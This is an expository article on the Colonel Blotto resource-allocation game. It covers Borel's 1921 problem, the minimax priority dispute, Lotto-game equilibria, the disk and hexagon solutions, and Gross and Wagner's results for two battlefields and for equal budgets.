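# The Colonel Blotto game: what has been solved since Borel and what remains open

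## The rules, mixed strategies and the game with average budgets

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed budget, which may stand for troops, campaign money or research staff, over the same set of battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921, before John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the central result on two-player games of pure conflict. Researchers have since used the game to study elections, patent races and the defence of computer networks. Optimal play is hard to find, and after more than a century exact formulas cover only some cases.

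### The rules

The battlefields are numbered from 1 to n, and v_i is the value of battlefield i, with all the values adding up to 1. In the basic game the values are common, meaning that both players value each battlefield alike. Values are player-specific if they may differ between the players. The stronger player has a budget of 1 and the weaker a budget of b, with b greater than 0 and at most 1. Each player chooses an allocation, which is a list of n nonnegative bids whose sum is at most the player's budget. The player who bids more on a battlefield wins its whole value, and players who bid the same amount split it. Unspent budget is worth nothing, so neither player has a reason to save.

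A player's share is the fraction of the total value that the player wins, with ties split. The margin is value won minus value lost, which equals 2 × share − 1. The game is constant-sum because the two players' shares always add up to 1.

Players in the continuous game can divide their budgets into bids of any size, while those in the discrete game have A and B soldiers in total and must bid whole numbers of them. The two versions need different mathematics, and everything from here to the discussion of algorithms concerns the continuous game.

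Papers treat ties differently. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey for control engineers, give every tie to the same player. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, split ties. They note that the choice does not affect their results but can matter when the budgets are far apart.

Suppose three battlefields are worth 1/3 each, and the players have budgets of 1 and 0.9. If the stronger player bids 1/3 on each battlefield, a weaker player who knows this can bid 0.45, 0.45 and 0 and win two of them, for a share of 2/3 and a margin of 1/3. The stronger player could win all three battlefields against those bids with 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, but the weaker player could then win the first and third with 0.47, 0 and 0.43. Whatever the two players bid, at least one of them could do better by changing bids.

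If b is below 1, the weaker player loses every battlefield with any fixed allocation the opponent knows, because the stronger player can copy it and add a little of the surplus to each bid. A fixed allocation by the stronger player does better, but is still vulnerable. Its largest bid is at least 1/n, so the weaker player can give up that battlefield and outbid the stronger player on all the others for at most slightly more than 1 − 1/n. With three equal battlefields, any b above 2/3 is therefore enough to win two of them against a known allocation.

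Fixed allocations can be stable when the budgets are very unequal. If the weaker player's budget b is below 1/n, the stronger player wins every battlefield by bidding 1/n on each, because the weaker player cannot match even one of those bids. For every b strictly between 1/n and 1, no pair of fixed allocations is stable. The stronger player can always respond to the weaker player's allocation with one that wins every battlefield. But at least one bid in that response is at most 1/n, so the weaker player could then outbid it and win that battlefield.

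### Randomising

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, from which the player draws one. An opponent who knows the distribution still does not know the draw. The two players draw independently, and each tries to maximize their expected share.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player may gain by changing alone, but by at most ε. Because the game is constant-sum, one test works for both. Let U be the largest share the stronger player could get against the weaker player's strategy, and W the largest share the weaker could get against the stronger player's. The shares they receive add up to 1, so their largest possible gains from changing add up to U + W − 1. If this sum is zero, the pair is an equilibrium, and if it is at most ε, the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium. *Efficient Equilibrium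 Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) bases its proofs on this test. To compute U and W, it is enough to try fixed allocations, because the share from a mixed strategy is an average of the shares from its allocations.

(Strictly, "the most" is a limit that a player may approach without reaching. Against a known bid of 0.2 there is no smallest winning bid.)

In an equilibrium, each player's strategy guarantees that player a certain share whatever the opponent does, and the two guaranteed shares add up to 1. The stronger player's guaranteed share is the value of the game, and it is the same in every equilibrium. If two equilibria had different values, the stronger player could use the strategy from the one with the higher value, the weaker player could use the strategy from the other, and their guaranteed shares would add up to more than the total available. A player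 can therefore use an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium, if any, the opponent is playing.

Von Neumann's theorem does not guarantee that the continuous Blotto game has a value, because the theorem covers games with finitely many pure strategies and this game has infinitely many. Its payoffs also jump at ties, so earlier papers relied on general existence theorems for discontinuous games. According to Bichler and Ghosh, the hypotheses of those theorems can fail here. They prove directly that the best payoffs the two players can guarantee themselves add up to 1, for all budgets and common values.

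### Marginals and joint distributions

Write X for the stronger player's random allocation and Y for the weaker player's. The stronger player's expected share is the sum, over all battlefields i, of

v_i × [ P(X_i > Y_i) + ½ P(X_i = Y_i) ].

A player's expected share is the sum of the expected winnings on each battlefield, even when the player's bids on different battlefields depend on one another. The two players' bids on any battlefield are independent because the players draw independently. The expected share therefore depends only on the marginal distributions, which are the distributions of each player's bid on each battlefield taken alone. Whether the opponent tends to bid high on battlefield 2 when bidding high on battlefield 1 does not affect either player's expected payoff. If the opponent bids at most s on battlefield i with probability F(s), and bids exactly s with probability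 zero, then a bid of s earns v_i × F(s) on average.

Whether a mixed strategy stays within the budget depends on how it combines bids across battlefields. Suppose there are two battlefields and a budget of 1. One player tosses a coin and bids either (1/4, 3/4) or (3/4, 1/4). Another tosses a coin and bids either (1/4, 1/4) or (3/4, 3/4). On each battlefield, both players bid 1/4 half the time and 3/4 half the time, so their marginals agree and they would have the same expected payoff against any opponent. But the second player's strategy is not allowed in Colonel Blotto, because half the time its bids total 1.5.

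Nearly every solution of the game uses this split. One first looks for marginals that do well against each other, and then for a coupling, a joint distribution that has those marginals and, in this game, respects the budget on every draw. In the doctoral dissertation *The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson separates each player's best reply into a set of marginals and a rule that joins them. Finding the marginals is much easier if one ignores the need for a coupling.

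### The General Lotto game

The General Lotto game changes only one rule of the Colonel Blotto game, by requiring a player's spending to equal the budget only on average. A player with a budget of 1 may spend 2 on some draws as long as lower spending on others brings the average back to 1.

The name General Lotto comes from *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (Hart, 2008), which solved a version with whole-number bids, but the idea is older. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 2011, reprinting a 1980 paper) considered two investors with one unit of capital each, who choose random investments that cost one unit on average. It found that an investor who wants to finish ahead should scale a fixed portfolio by a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. In *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson,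 1993), the players are election candidates who draw their promises to voters from a distribution with mean 1.

Average spending is a sum of averages, one for each battlefield. In the Lotto game the budget, like the payoff, thus depends only on the marginals, and the joint distribution drops out of the problem altogether. What still ties the battlefields together is that they draw on the same budget, and a price can take care of that. Let λ be the price of a unit of budget to the weaker player, measured in share. The weaker player then chooses each bid y so as to maximise

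v_i × F(y) − λy,

where F describes the stronger player's bid on battlefield i. Someone who randomises over a whole range of bids must be indifferent among them, or some would be better than others and the rest would drop out. So over that range v_i × F(y) equals λy plus a constant, which means that F is a straight line, and a player whose F is a straight line bids uniformly. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the weaker player bids uniformly too, apart from a possible lump of probability at 0. Kovenock and Roberson read this as an auction on each battlefield in which both bidders pay what they bid, with v_i/λ as the prize.

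Three more observations fix the numbers.

Both players' ranges of bids on a battlefield must have the same maximum, since neither player bids more than is needed to win for certain. They cannot both bid 0 with positive probability, because either would then gain by raising a bid of 0 slightly and turning ties into wins. If either player does bid 0 with positive probability, it is the weaker one, who has the smaller budget.

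If the stronger player bids uniformly from 0 to h_i on battlefield i, the weaker player gains v_i/h_i from each extra unit of budget spent there. This gain must be the same on every battlefield, or the weaker player would shift budget to where it is higher, so h_i is proportional to v_i. The stronger player's average spending is half the sum of the h_i and must equal 1, so h_i = 2v_i.

Now let the weaker player make a positive bid on battlefield i with probability q. By the same reasoning q is equal on all battlefields. The average positive bid is v_i, so total spending averages q, and q must equal b. The equilibrium is therefore this:

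- The stronger player's bid on battlefield i is uniform on [0, 2v_i].
- The weaker player bids 0 there with probability 1 − b, and otherwise uniformly on [0, 2v_i].

A derivation of this kind assumes some regularity, so it is safer to check the result directly. Against a uniform bid on [0, 2v_i], a bid of y by the weaker player wins with probability y/(2v_i), or with certainty if y is larger than 2v_i, so it earns at most v_i × y/(2v_i) = y/2. Summed over battlefields, the weaker player earns at most half of what he or she spends, and since spending averages b, no strategy earns more than b/2.

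The stronger player faces an opponent who is absent from each battlefield with probability 1 − b. A positive bid x up to 2v_i wins with probability (1 − b) + b × x/(2v_i) and so earns

v_i × (1 − b) + (b/2) × x.

When b is below 1, a bid of 0 earns less than this formula gives, because it only ties with an absent opponent. A bid above 2v_i earns v_i, which is no more than the formula gives. Since the values add up to 1 and spending averages at most 1, the total over all battlefields is at most (1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2.

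The two limits, b/2 and 1 − b/2, add up to 1, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium by the test above. The limits are the players' shares.

The weaker player contests a fraction b of the battlefields on average and concedes the rest. On a contested battlefield, the weaker player's bid has the same distribution as the stronger player's and wins half the time, so the weaker player's share is b/2. In the example with budgets 1 and 0.9, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45, both players bid between 0 and 2/3 on every battlefield, and the weaker player leaves each one empty 10% of the time. The stronger player's margin is 1 − b, the difference between the budgets. Paarporn and Marden point out that the payoffs don't depend on the number of battlefields or on how the value is spread over them.

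Kovenock and Roberson also show that the equilibrium marginals of the Lotto game are unique when the players have common values. With player-specific values, there can be several equilibria with different payoffs.

### Back to hard budgets

Both limits in the check apply to what a player can earn per unit spent, so they also hold for a player who must stay within budget on every draw. If both players can couple the Lotto marginals so that every draw stays within budget, the resulting strategies are also an equilibrium of the Blotto game, with the same shares.

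The bids cannot be drawn independently, because their total would often exceed the budget. With three equal battlefields, the stronger player's bids are each uniform on [0, 2/3]. If they are independent, their total is symmetric around 1, so it exceeds the budget of 1 on half of all draws, and it can come close to 2. The weaker player, with b = 0.9, would overspend on just under half of draws. A valid coupling must keep the total within the budget on every draw. Since the Lotto marginals use the whole budget on average, the total must equal the budget every time, so a high bid on one battlefield has to come with low bids elsewhere.

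Sometimes this is easy to arrange, as with four battlefields worth 1/4 each and budgets of 1 and 1/2. In the Lotto marginals, the stronger player's bid on each battlefield is uniform on [0, 1/2], while the weaker player's is 0 half the time and otherwise uniform on the same interval. The stronger player can group the battlefields into two pairs, draw a number Z uniformly from [0, 1/2], bid Z and 1/2 − Z on the first pair, and do the same with a fresh draw on the second. Each bid is then uniform on [0, 1/2], and the total is always 1. The weaker player can toss a coin to choose a pair, draw Z in the same way, bid Z and 1/2 − Z on that pair, and bid nothing on the other, for a total that is always 1/2. Both strategies have the right marginals and always meet the budget, so they form an exact equilibrium of the Blotto game, with shares of 3/4 and 1/4.

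The method already fails with three battlefields and the same budgets. The weaker player's marginal on each battlefield now extends to 2/3 and gives probability 1/8 to bids above 1/2, the player's entire budget. No joint distribution with these marginals can stay within that budget. In general, the weaker player's bids on battlefield i reach up to 2v_i, so b must be at least 2v_i for every i. If all n battlefields have equal value, b must be at least 2/n. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* (2022) shows that the condition b ≥ 2v_i for every i is also sufficient.

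Below the limit, hard budgets hurt the weaker player. The stronger player's bids also go up to 2v_i, but that player has a budget of 1 to cover them. Bichler and Ghosh's coupling works for one player at a time, and it works for the stronger player whenever no battlefield carries more than half the total value. In all those games the stronger player still secures 1 − b/2 under hard budgets, however small b is, so the weaker player cannot do better than in the Lotto game and may do worse. With three battlefields and b = 0.3, for example, the weaker player gets nothing in the Blotto game but 0.15 in the Lotto game, where it can concede most battlefields and bid far more than 0.3 on some draws.

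For equal battlefields, the weaker player's Blotto share equals the Lotto share, b/2, when b is between 2/n and 1, and is lower than b/2 when b is smaller. The gap shrinks as the number of battlefields grows, and Paarporn and Marden consider the Lotto game a good approximation for about ten or more battlefields. The approximation is poor when there are few battlefields and the budgets are very unequal, and these games require new marginals.

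### What it means to solve the game

A Blotto game may be called "solved" in quite different senses, and a case can be solved in one sense but entirely open in another.

The most basic part of a solution is the game's value. With equal budgets this is 1/2 by symmetry, but players cannot work out how to bid from the value alone.

Equilibrium marginals determine the payoffs and show which replies are best. An economist who wants to know how often a party will abandon a district may need only the marginals, but a player also needs a coupling, which is a joint distribution that has those marginals. For equally valued battlefields, Roberson therefore claims both to describe the equilibrium marginals fully and to construct joint distributions that have them.

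A player who only wants to guarantee the value of the game needs just one playable equilibrium, since all equilibria have the same value. Predicting play requires finding all the equilibria, because real opponents may settle on any of them. Even when the marginals are unique, the equilibrium strategy may not be. For three equal battlefields and equal budgets, every feasible strategy whose marginals are uniform on [0, 2/3] is an equilibrium strategy. The classic examples spread their allocations over a two-dimensional region, and Weinstein's *Two Notes on the Blotto Game* adds one whose allocations lie on a one-dimensional set.

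Computer scientists look for an algorithm that takes the budgets and values of a particular game and returns strategies for it, rather than a formula. The usual standard is polynomial time, which means that the running time is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input. Whether an algorithm meets this standard can depend on how that size is measured. A budget of a million soldiers has only seven digits, so a procedure whose running time grows with the number of soldiers is far slower on large armies than one whose running time grows with the number of digits. For the discrete game, exact algorithms exist that are polynomial in the number of battlefields and the number of soldiers. Dziubiński (2025) was looking for explicit formulas when writing that the solution for all parameter values is largely unknown.

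In the continuous game with three equal battlefields and equal budgets, the equilibrium bids are spread continuously over an interval, so a program that outputs only fractions cannot sample from an exact equilibrium. Bichler and Ghosh describe an exact algorithm for games with b at least 2v_i on every battlefield, but they assume an idealised machine that performs each operation on real numbers in one step and draws real numbers uniformly at random.

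An approximate algorithm avoids the problem by computing an ε-Nash equilibrium. The strongest common form is the fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), which reaches any accuracy ε in time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of digits in the input. Bichler and Ghosh's FPTAS covers the continuous two-player game with common values for every b, including the range where the Lotto marginals fail. It returns a pair of strategies that players can sample from, but no formula for the value or the marginals.

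## 1921 to 1938: Borel's problem and the first solution for three battlefields

The first case of the Colonel Blotto game to be solved was the one with three battlefields of equal value and equal budgets. It is also the smallest nontrivial case. With two equal battlefields, players who have equal budgets and spend everything always get half the value each, because a player who bids more on one battlefield must bid less on the other. Adding a third battlefield lets a player win two of the three. A solution was published in 1938, although some accounts date it to 1921, when Borel posed the problem.

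### Borel's note of 1921

Before Borel, mathematicians had analysed individual games, such as le Her (a card game) by James Waldegrave, baccarat by Joseph Bertrand, and chess by Ernst Zermelo. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, credits Borel with the first attempt at a general mathematical theory of games.

The 1921 note deals with symmetric games between two players, A and B, who choose from the same finite list of "methods of play", now called pure strategies. Each is a complete plan, chosen before the game, for what the player will do in every situation. Jean Ville, who worked with Borel as a doctoral student in the 1930s, describes them as instruction manuals in a memoir translated as Ville (2009), in *Game theory, duality, economic growth*. In the Blotto game, a pure strategy is an allocation.

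If A uses strategy i and B uses strategy k, A wins with probability ½ + α_ik and B with probability ½ + α_ki. The two probabilities add up to 1, so α_ik = −α_ki, a property called skew-symmetry. There may be no best strategy, since the first may beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Borel therefore let a player choose among the strategies at random, introducing mixed strategies seven years before von Neumann's paper on the minimax theorem. He then asked whether A could choose the probabilities to win half the time whatever B does.

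He found that the answer is yes for three pure strategies. If a = α_12, b = α_23 and c = α_31 are all positive, the strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player who uses strategies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities proportional to b, c and a then wins exactly half the time. Against strategy 1, for instance, the player's advantage is proportional to c × (−a) + a × c, which is zero. The same weights work if all three numbers are negative, which reverses the circle. If there is no circle, one strategy loses to neither of the others, and the player can use it alone.

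In 1921 Borel expected the answer to be no, in general, for more than three strategies. By 1923 he had found that it was still yes for five. He then thought that seven would probably work too, but not larger numbers. He considered only odd numbers because, as Kjeldsen explains, a skew-symmetric table with an odd number of rows has determinant zero, so the equations for the weights always have a nonzero solution. The difficulty is that the equations do not guarantee nonnegative weights, which probabilities require. In a 1924 book chapter Borel replaced the chance of winning with a sum of money and kept his opinion. In a 1926 note he set out both possibilities and left the question open.

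Historians disagree about the source of these doubts. Luca Dell'Aglio argues that Borel thought of mixed strategies in psychological terms, so that the better observer of the opponent would always keep an advantage. Kjeldsen is not convinced, because the strategies Borel calculated for three and five cases protect a player even from an opponent who has discovered them. On Kjeldsen's reading, Borel had these doubts because he examined one player's mixed strategy at a time. Von Neumann considered both players together, which led him to compare the most one player can guarantee with the least to which the other can hold that player.

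The note's title, which the Econometric Society (1953) printed in English as "The Theory of Play and Integral Equations with Skew Symmetric Kernels", links this theory to battlefields. When a strategy consists of numbers that can vary continuously, as in the Blotto game, the table α_ik becomes a function of two variables, called a kernel, and the sums over strategies become integrals. Homburg (2011), in *Colonel Blotto und seine ökonomischen Anwendungen*, traces the game to the 1921 note and regards the note as the oldest paper in game theory.

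### The minimax theorem and the dispute of 1953

Von Neumann answered Borel's question in 1928 by proving that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold that player to. In a symmetric game this value is an even split, so a strategy of the kind Borel wanted exists for any finite number of pure strategies.

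Von Neumann said that he had worked independently and had learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the printer's proofs of his paper. Kjeldsen believes him. Von Neumann had lectured on the theorem in Göttingen in December 1926 and submitted the paper in July 1927, but he did not have a summary presented to the Academy of Sciences in Paris until May 1928, when Borel presented it. Someone who knew that Borel was working on the same problem would hardly have waited so long.

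The question of priority came up again in 1953, when the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet arranged for *Econometrica* to publish three of Borel's notes in English, translated by L. J. Savage. Few game theorists had known of them. Fréchet's introduction called Borel the initiator of the field. In a commentary, he argued that Borel had been the first to see the importance of whether the minimax theorem held for any number of strategies, and had proved it for three and five. He also thought little of the theorem as mathematics. In his view, von Neumann had "simply entered an open door", because Hermann Minkowski, Gyula Farkas and others had already proved equivalent results about systems of linear inequalities.

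Von Neumann was very angry, by Savage's account. In his published reply he granted that Borel had introduced pure and mixed strategies, but he held that this was worth little without the minimax theorem, which Borel had neither proved nor guessed to be true. "There could be no theory of games on these bases without that theorem," he wrote. He added that the connection with linear inequalities had been far from obvious between 1921 and 1938, and that steps in mathematics always look easier in hindsight.

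The record supports von Neumann on the second point. Kjeldsen finds no trace of linear inequalities in the 1928 proof, and in 1937 von Neumann still called a connection of this sort odd. On the first point, Fréchet's claim that Borel originated the concepts stands, since von Neumann conceded it. Neither achievement solved the Blotto game. Von Neumann's theorem does not cover the continuous game, and where it does apply, it shows that optimal strategies exist without identifying them.

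### Who solved the game, and when

Paarporn and Marden write that Borel derived equilibrium strategies for three equal battlefields and equal budgets in 1921. But Dziubiński (2025) writes in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* that Borel proposed the game in 1921 and that Borel and Ville solved it in 1938.

The evidence favours 1938 as the date of the first solution for three battlefields. The positive result that Kjeldsen reports from the 1921 note is for games with three pure strategies, which are easy to confuse with games with three battlefields, but the latter have infinitely many pure strategies. Borel also believed at the time that games with more than three pure strategies would generally have no solution of the kind he wanted. If he had solved one with infinitely many, it would have been a remarkable exception, and he would probably have mentioned it in his notes of the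 next five years.

According to Laslier and Picard's *Distributive politics* (2000), Borel presented the game and two solutions in his probability course at the University of Paris in 1936–37. He used it as an example of a game in which the players' psychology is fundamental. Ville edited the course, which was published in 1938 as part of Borel's treatise on probability. The usual credit to "Borel and Ville" is accurate for the publication, but the solutions seem to have been Borel's.

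Ville's contribution to the volume was a new proof of the minimax theorem. He recalls that von Neumann's proof could not be used in an elementary course, and that he wanted one that showed the real reason for the result. In terms of games, his key step shows that if a player can answer every mixed strategy of the opponent with some pure strategy that earns at least v, then the player has a single mixed strategy that earns at least v whatever the opponent does. The proof uses only the algebra of linear inequalities. The economist Oskar Morgenstern came across it by chance in a library in Princeton, and he and von Neumann adopted a similar approach in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Borel's chapter on games in the same volume as Ville's proof does not mention von Neumann, an omission that the historian Robert Leonard considers deliberate.

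### The disk solution

Suppose both players have a budget of 1 and each battlefield is worth 1/3. Neither player can win all three battlefields, because each player's bids add up to 1. Ties aside, one player wins two and the other wins one, so maximising the chance of winning two also maximises the expected share.

As in the Lotto game, each bid should be uniform on [0, 2/3]. The remaining problem is to find a coupling in which the three bids always add up to 1.

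Borel's geometric solution uses an equilateral triangle of height 1, with each side standing for a battlefield. The distances from any point in the triangle to the three sides add up to 1, so they can serve as the three bids from a budget of 1. Every way of spending the whole budget corresponds to one point. The centre is the even split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and each corner represents spending everything on one battlefield.

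The largest circle that fits inside the triangle has radius r = 1/3 and touches all three sides. Across the disk inside it, the distance to any one side ranges from 0 to 2/3, as required. The disk contains the allocations whose squared bids add up to at most 1/2. The remaining question is how to spread the probability over the disk.

The probability has to be denser near the edge of the disk than an even spread would make it. With an even spread, the distance to a side would take middling values too often, because the disk is widest in the middle. An opponent could then bid 1/2, 1/2 and 0, win each of the first two battlefields about 80% of the time, and win about 53.6% of the battlefields on average.

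To get the right amount, place a hemisphere on the disk like a dome, choose a point evenly over its surface, and drop it straight down. The dome is steep near the rim, so a good deal of surface lies above a thin outer ring of the disk. At distance ρ from the centre, the density is

1 / (2πr√(r² − ρ²)).

The probability density is lowest at the centre of the disk and grows without limit towards the rim. Half of all draws land in the outermost quarter of the disk's area.

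The marginals are uniform because of a fact about spheres that goes back to Archimedes. If two parallel planes cut a sphere, the area of surface between them depends only on how far apart they are. In a sphere of radius r, a thin slice of thickness h at distance t from the centre has circumference 2π√(r² − t²), which shrinks as t grows. But the surface also slopes more as t grows, which increases the strip's width from h to h × r/√(r² − t²). The square roots cancel when the circumference is multiplied by the width, so the area is 2πrh for every t.

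Two vertical planes parallel to one side of the triangle and a distance h apart enclose the points for which the bid on that side's battlefield lies in a given interval of length h. The hemisphere contains half of the full sphere's slice between these planes, an area of πrh out of the hemisphere's total of 2πr², so the bid falls in that interval with probability h/(2r) = 3h/2. This probability is the same for every interval of length h between 0 and 2/3, so the bid is uniform on that range. The same argument applies to the other two sides.

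Laslier and Picard give formulas from which a player can draw an allocation. Choose a height z uniformly between 0 and 1, as a fraction of the dome's radius, and a direction θ uniformly between 0° and 360°. (The height is uniform by Archimedes' result again, this time with horizontal slices.) With s = √(1 − z²), the bids are

- x₁ = ⅓ × [1 − s × cos θ]
- x₂ = ⅓ × [1 − s × cos(θ − 120°)]
- x₃ = ⅓ × [1 − s × cos(θ − 240°)].

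The three cosines sum to zero, so the bids add up to 1 on every draw. If z is 0.6 and θ is 40°, then s is 0.8 and the bids are 0.129, 0.287 and 0.584, none of them above 2/3. Against an opponent who also plays the disk solution, these bids win their battlefields with probabilities of about 0.194, 0.431 and 0.876, so the expected share of battlefields won is 1/2.

Any other allocation that uses the whole budget with no bid above 2/3 would have done equally well. A larger bid wastes part of the budget. For example, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) earns only 0.433. Laslier and Picard use this to show that an optimal strategy bids above 2/3 with probability zero, since otherwise it would earn less than 1/2 against the disk solution. In their setting, where the battlefields are voters, this means that neither party offers any voter more than twice the average.

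Laslier and Picard also use the construction to prove that this game has an equilibrium, without relying on a general existence theorem.

### The hexagon and other solutions

Payoffs depend only on the three marginal distributions, so any other strategy with the same marginals as the disk strategy is also optimal.

Borel's course already contained a second solution, which Laslier and Picard call the hexagonal solution. Cutting off the corners of the triangle, where some bid exceeds 2/3, leaves a regular hexagon, and this solution draws bids from all of it. Gross and Wagner (1950) describe its density in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the US Air Force's RAND research project. The density is zero at the centre, rises linearly towards the edge, and is the same all along the perimeter.

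They leave it to the reader to check that the marginals are uniform. One way is to divide the hexagon into concentric hexagonal outlines, each s times the size of the outermost one. Sampling from the density is equivalent to drawing s between 0 and 1 with density 3s² and then choosing a point uniformly along that outline. On the two sides of the outline parallel to the triangle's first side, the bid on battlefield 1 is constant, at 1/3 − s/3 on one and 1/3 + s/3 on the other. Along the other four sides, the bid is uniformly distributed between those two values. Averaged over s, the four slanting sides contribute a density of (3/2) × (1 − 9t²) at distance t from 1/3, and the two parallel sides contribute (3/2) × 9t². The sum is 3/2 for every t up to 1/3, which is the uniform density on [0, 2/3].

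Someone watching many rounds of play could tell the two solutions apart, because only the hexagonal one ever produces allocations close to (0, 1/3, 2/3). These allocations put almost nothing on one battlefield and about twice the average bid on another. The disk solution never produces them because they lie outside the circle.

Gross and Wagner then replace the hexagon with six copies, each a third as wide, centred on the six orderings of (1/9, 3/9, 5/9). The player rolls a die to select a copy and draws from it as before. On each battlefield, two of the copies give bids that are uniform between 0 and 2/9, two between 2/9 and 4/9, and two between 4/9 and 2/3, so the overall bid is still uniform on [0, 2/3]. The player can replace each small hexagon with six smaller ones in the same way, and every round removes a third of the remaining area, so optimal strategies can be confined to an arbitrarily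 small area of the triangle. Gross and Wagner call the patterns snowflakes, and note that a small hemisphere can replace any of the hexagons. Sobolev's *On a game of Borel* (1970) gave another class of solutions to the same game.

All these strategies have uniform marginals. Gross and Wagner believed that every solution must have them, but could not prove it. In 2000, Laslier and Picard still called this a conjecture, proved only for strategies that have a density and a suitably connected range of allocations. Roberson fully described the equilibrium marginals in 2006.

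## 1949 to 1971: two battlefields, and many battlefields with equal armies

The next solutions after Borel's course came from American military research, where the game also got its name. In 1950 Gross and Wagner solved it for two battlefields with any budgets, and for any number of equal battlefields when the budgets are equal. Paarporn and Marden call the two-battlefield result the state of the art for more than fifty years, which is accurate for games with unequal budgets.

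### The colonel and the memorandum

The statistician John Tukey used the name "Colonel Blotto" in 1949 in "A Problem in Strategy", a short item in *Econometrica*, a year before the memorandum that Paarporn and Marden credit with introducing it. Tukey wrote as if readers already knew the colonel. In *Colonel Richard's Game* (1989), an article on a related game of missile defence, Grometstein and Shoham traced him to a book of puzzles by Hubert Phillips, which they date to 1933. In the puzzle, three enemy units hold four mountain fortresses in an unknown arrangement, and Blotto has four units to occupy one or more of them. He scores for the enemy units he overcomes as well as for the fortresses he captures, so the scoring differs slightly from that of the modern game. Blotto's opponent had no name until 1959, when Samuel Karlin's textbook on game theory called him Captain Kije.

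Citations give different numbers for the memorandum. The document, dated 17 June 1950, is numbered RM-408 on its pages. RAND's catalogue entry for Gross and Wagner gives the same number and lists RM-424 as a supplement.

In the memorandum, Blotto and an enemy attack a set of hills at the same time, and Blotto's score is the margin. Military interest continued through the 1950s and 1960s; for example, D. W. Blackett published "Some Blotto Games" in the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly* in 1954.

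### Equal budgets: from the triangle to the polygon

For n equal battlefields and two budgets of 1, Gross and Wagner extended Borel's disk solution by replacing the triangle with a regular n-sided polygon, with one side for each battlefield. The player uses the hemisphere as before to pick a point in the largest circle that fits inside the polygon, then bids on each battlefield in proportion to the point's distance from that battlefield's side.

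Gross and Wagner called this solution obvious and did not prove it, but the proof is short. Lines from the point to the corners cut the polygon into n triangles. Each triangle's area is half the side length times the distance from the point to that side. The areas add up to the polygon's area and the sides are equally long, so the distances always add up to nr, where r is the circle's radius. Each distance is uniform on [0, 2r], by the same fact about spheres used for the disk. Dividing the distances by nr gives bids that are each uniform on [0, 2/n] and add up to 1. These are the Lotto marginals for equal battlefields, so the strategy is optimal.

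With s and θ drawn as in the disk solution, the bid on battlefield i is

x_i = (1/n) × [1 − s × cos(θ − 360° × (i − 1)/n)].

For five battlefields, s = 0.8 and θ = 40° give bids of about 0.077, 0.064, 0.239, 0.360 and 0.260. Neighbouring sides of the polygon tend to get similar bids, but an opponent cannot exploit this.

A stronger player can also use this strategy against a weaker opponent, but it does not supply a strategy for the weaker player. In 2006, Roberson solved the weaker player's side of the problem for three or more equal battlefields.

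The memorandum also covers three battlefields of unequal value with equal budgets. Blotto draws a triangle with sides of length v_1, v_2 and v_3, picks a point using the hemisphere as before, and joins it to the corners. His bids are the areas of the three small triangles as fractions of the whole. Each area is proportional to the side's length times a uniformly distributed distance, so the bid on battlefield i is uniform on [0, 2v_i], again as in the Lotto game. Such a triangle exists only if every battlefield is worth less than half the total. If one battlefield is worth half or more, Blotto sends everything there. According to RAND's summary, *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, an extension of the memorandum, gives a method for "the general symmetric case", which presumably means equal budgets with any number of battlefields of any value.

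### Two battlefields with budgets 1 and 2/3

Suppose two battlefields are worth 1/2 each. Neither player gains by holding anything back, so assume both spend everything. Each player's bid on the first battlefield then determines their whole allocation. If the stronger player bids x on the first battlefield and the weaker bids y, their bids on the second are 1 − x and 2/3 − y.

The weaker player can never win both battlefields, because that would take more than the stronger player's whole budget. The stronger player wins both if x > y and 1 − x > 2/3 − y, so x must exceed y by less than 1/3. Otherwise, ties aside, each player wins one battlefield. The stronger player's share is therefore 1/2 plus half the probability of winning both.

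The weaker player can bid 0, 1/3 or 2/3 on the first battlefield with equal probability. The stronger player wins both battlefields only if its bid x on the first exceeds the weaker player's by less than 1/3. Because the weaker player's possible bids are 1/3 apart, x can meet this condition for at most one of them. The stronger player therefore wins both battlefields at most a third of the time, for an average share of at most 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Ties do not raise this limit. A bid of exactly 1/3 earns 3/4 against two of the weaker player's allocations and 1/2 against the third, which also averages 2/3. The weaker player is thus sure of at least 1/3.

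The stronger player can bid 0.7/3, 1.5/3 or 2.3/3 (about 0.233, 0.5 or 0.767) on the first battlefield with equal chance. A bid wins both battlefields if it exceeds the weaker player's bid y by less than 1/3. At least one of the three bids does this for every y between 0 and 2/3, because the first bid is below 1/3, consecutive bids are only 0.267 apart, and the last bid is above 2/3. The stronger player therefore wins both battlefields at least a third of the time and at least one otherwise, which guarantees an average share of at least 2/3. This guarantee and the weaker player's add up to 1, so the strategies are an equilibrium.

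The stronger player's share for each pair of allocations shows what is going on:

| Stronger player's bids | Weaker bids 0 and 2/3 | Weaker bids 1/3 and 1/3 | Weaker bids 2/3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.233 and 0.767 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.767 and 0.233 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The players are in effect each picking one of three options, and the stronger player wins everything if the picks match.

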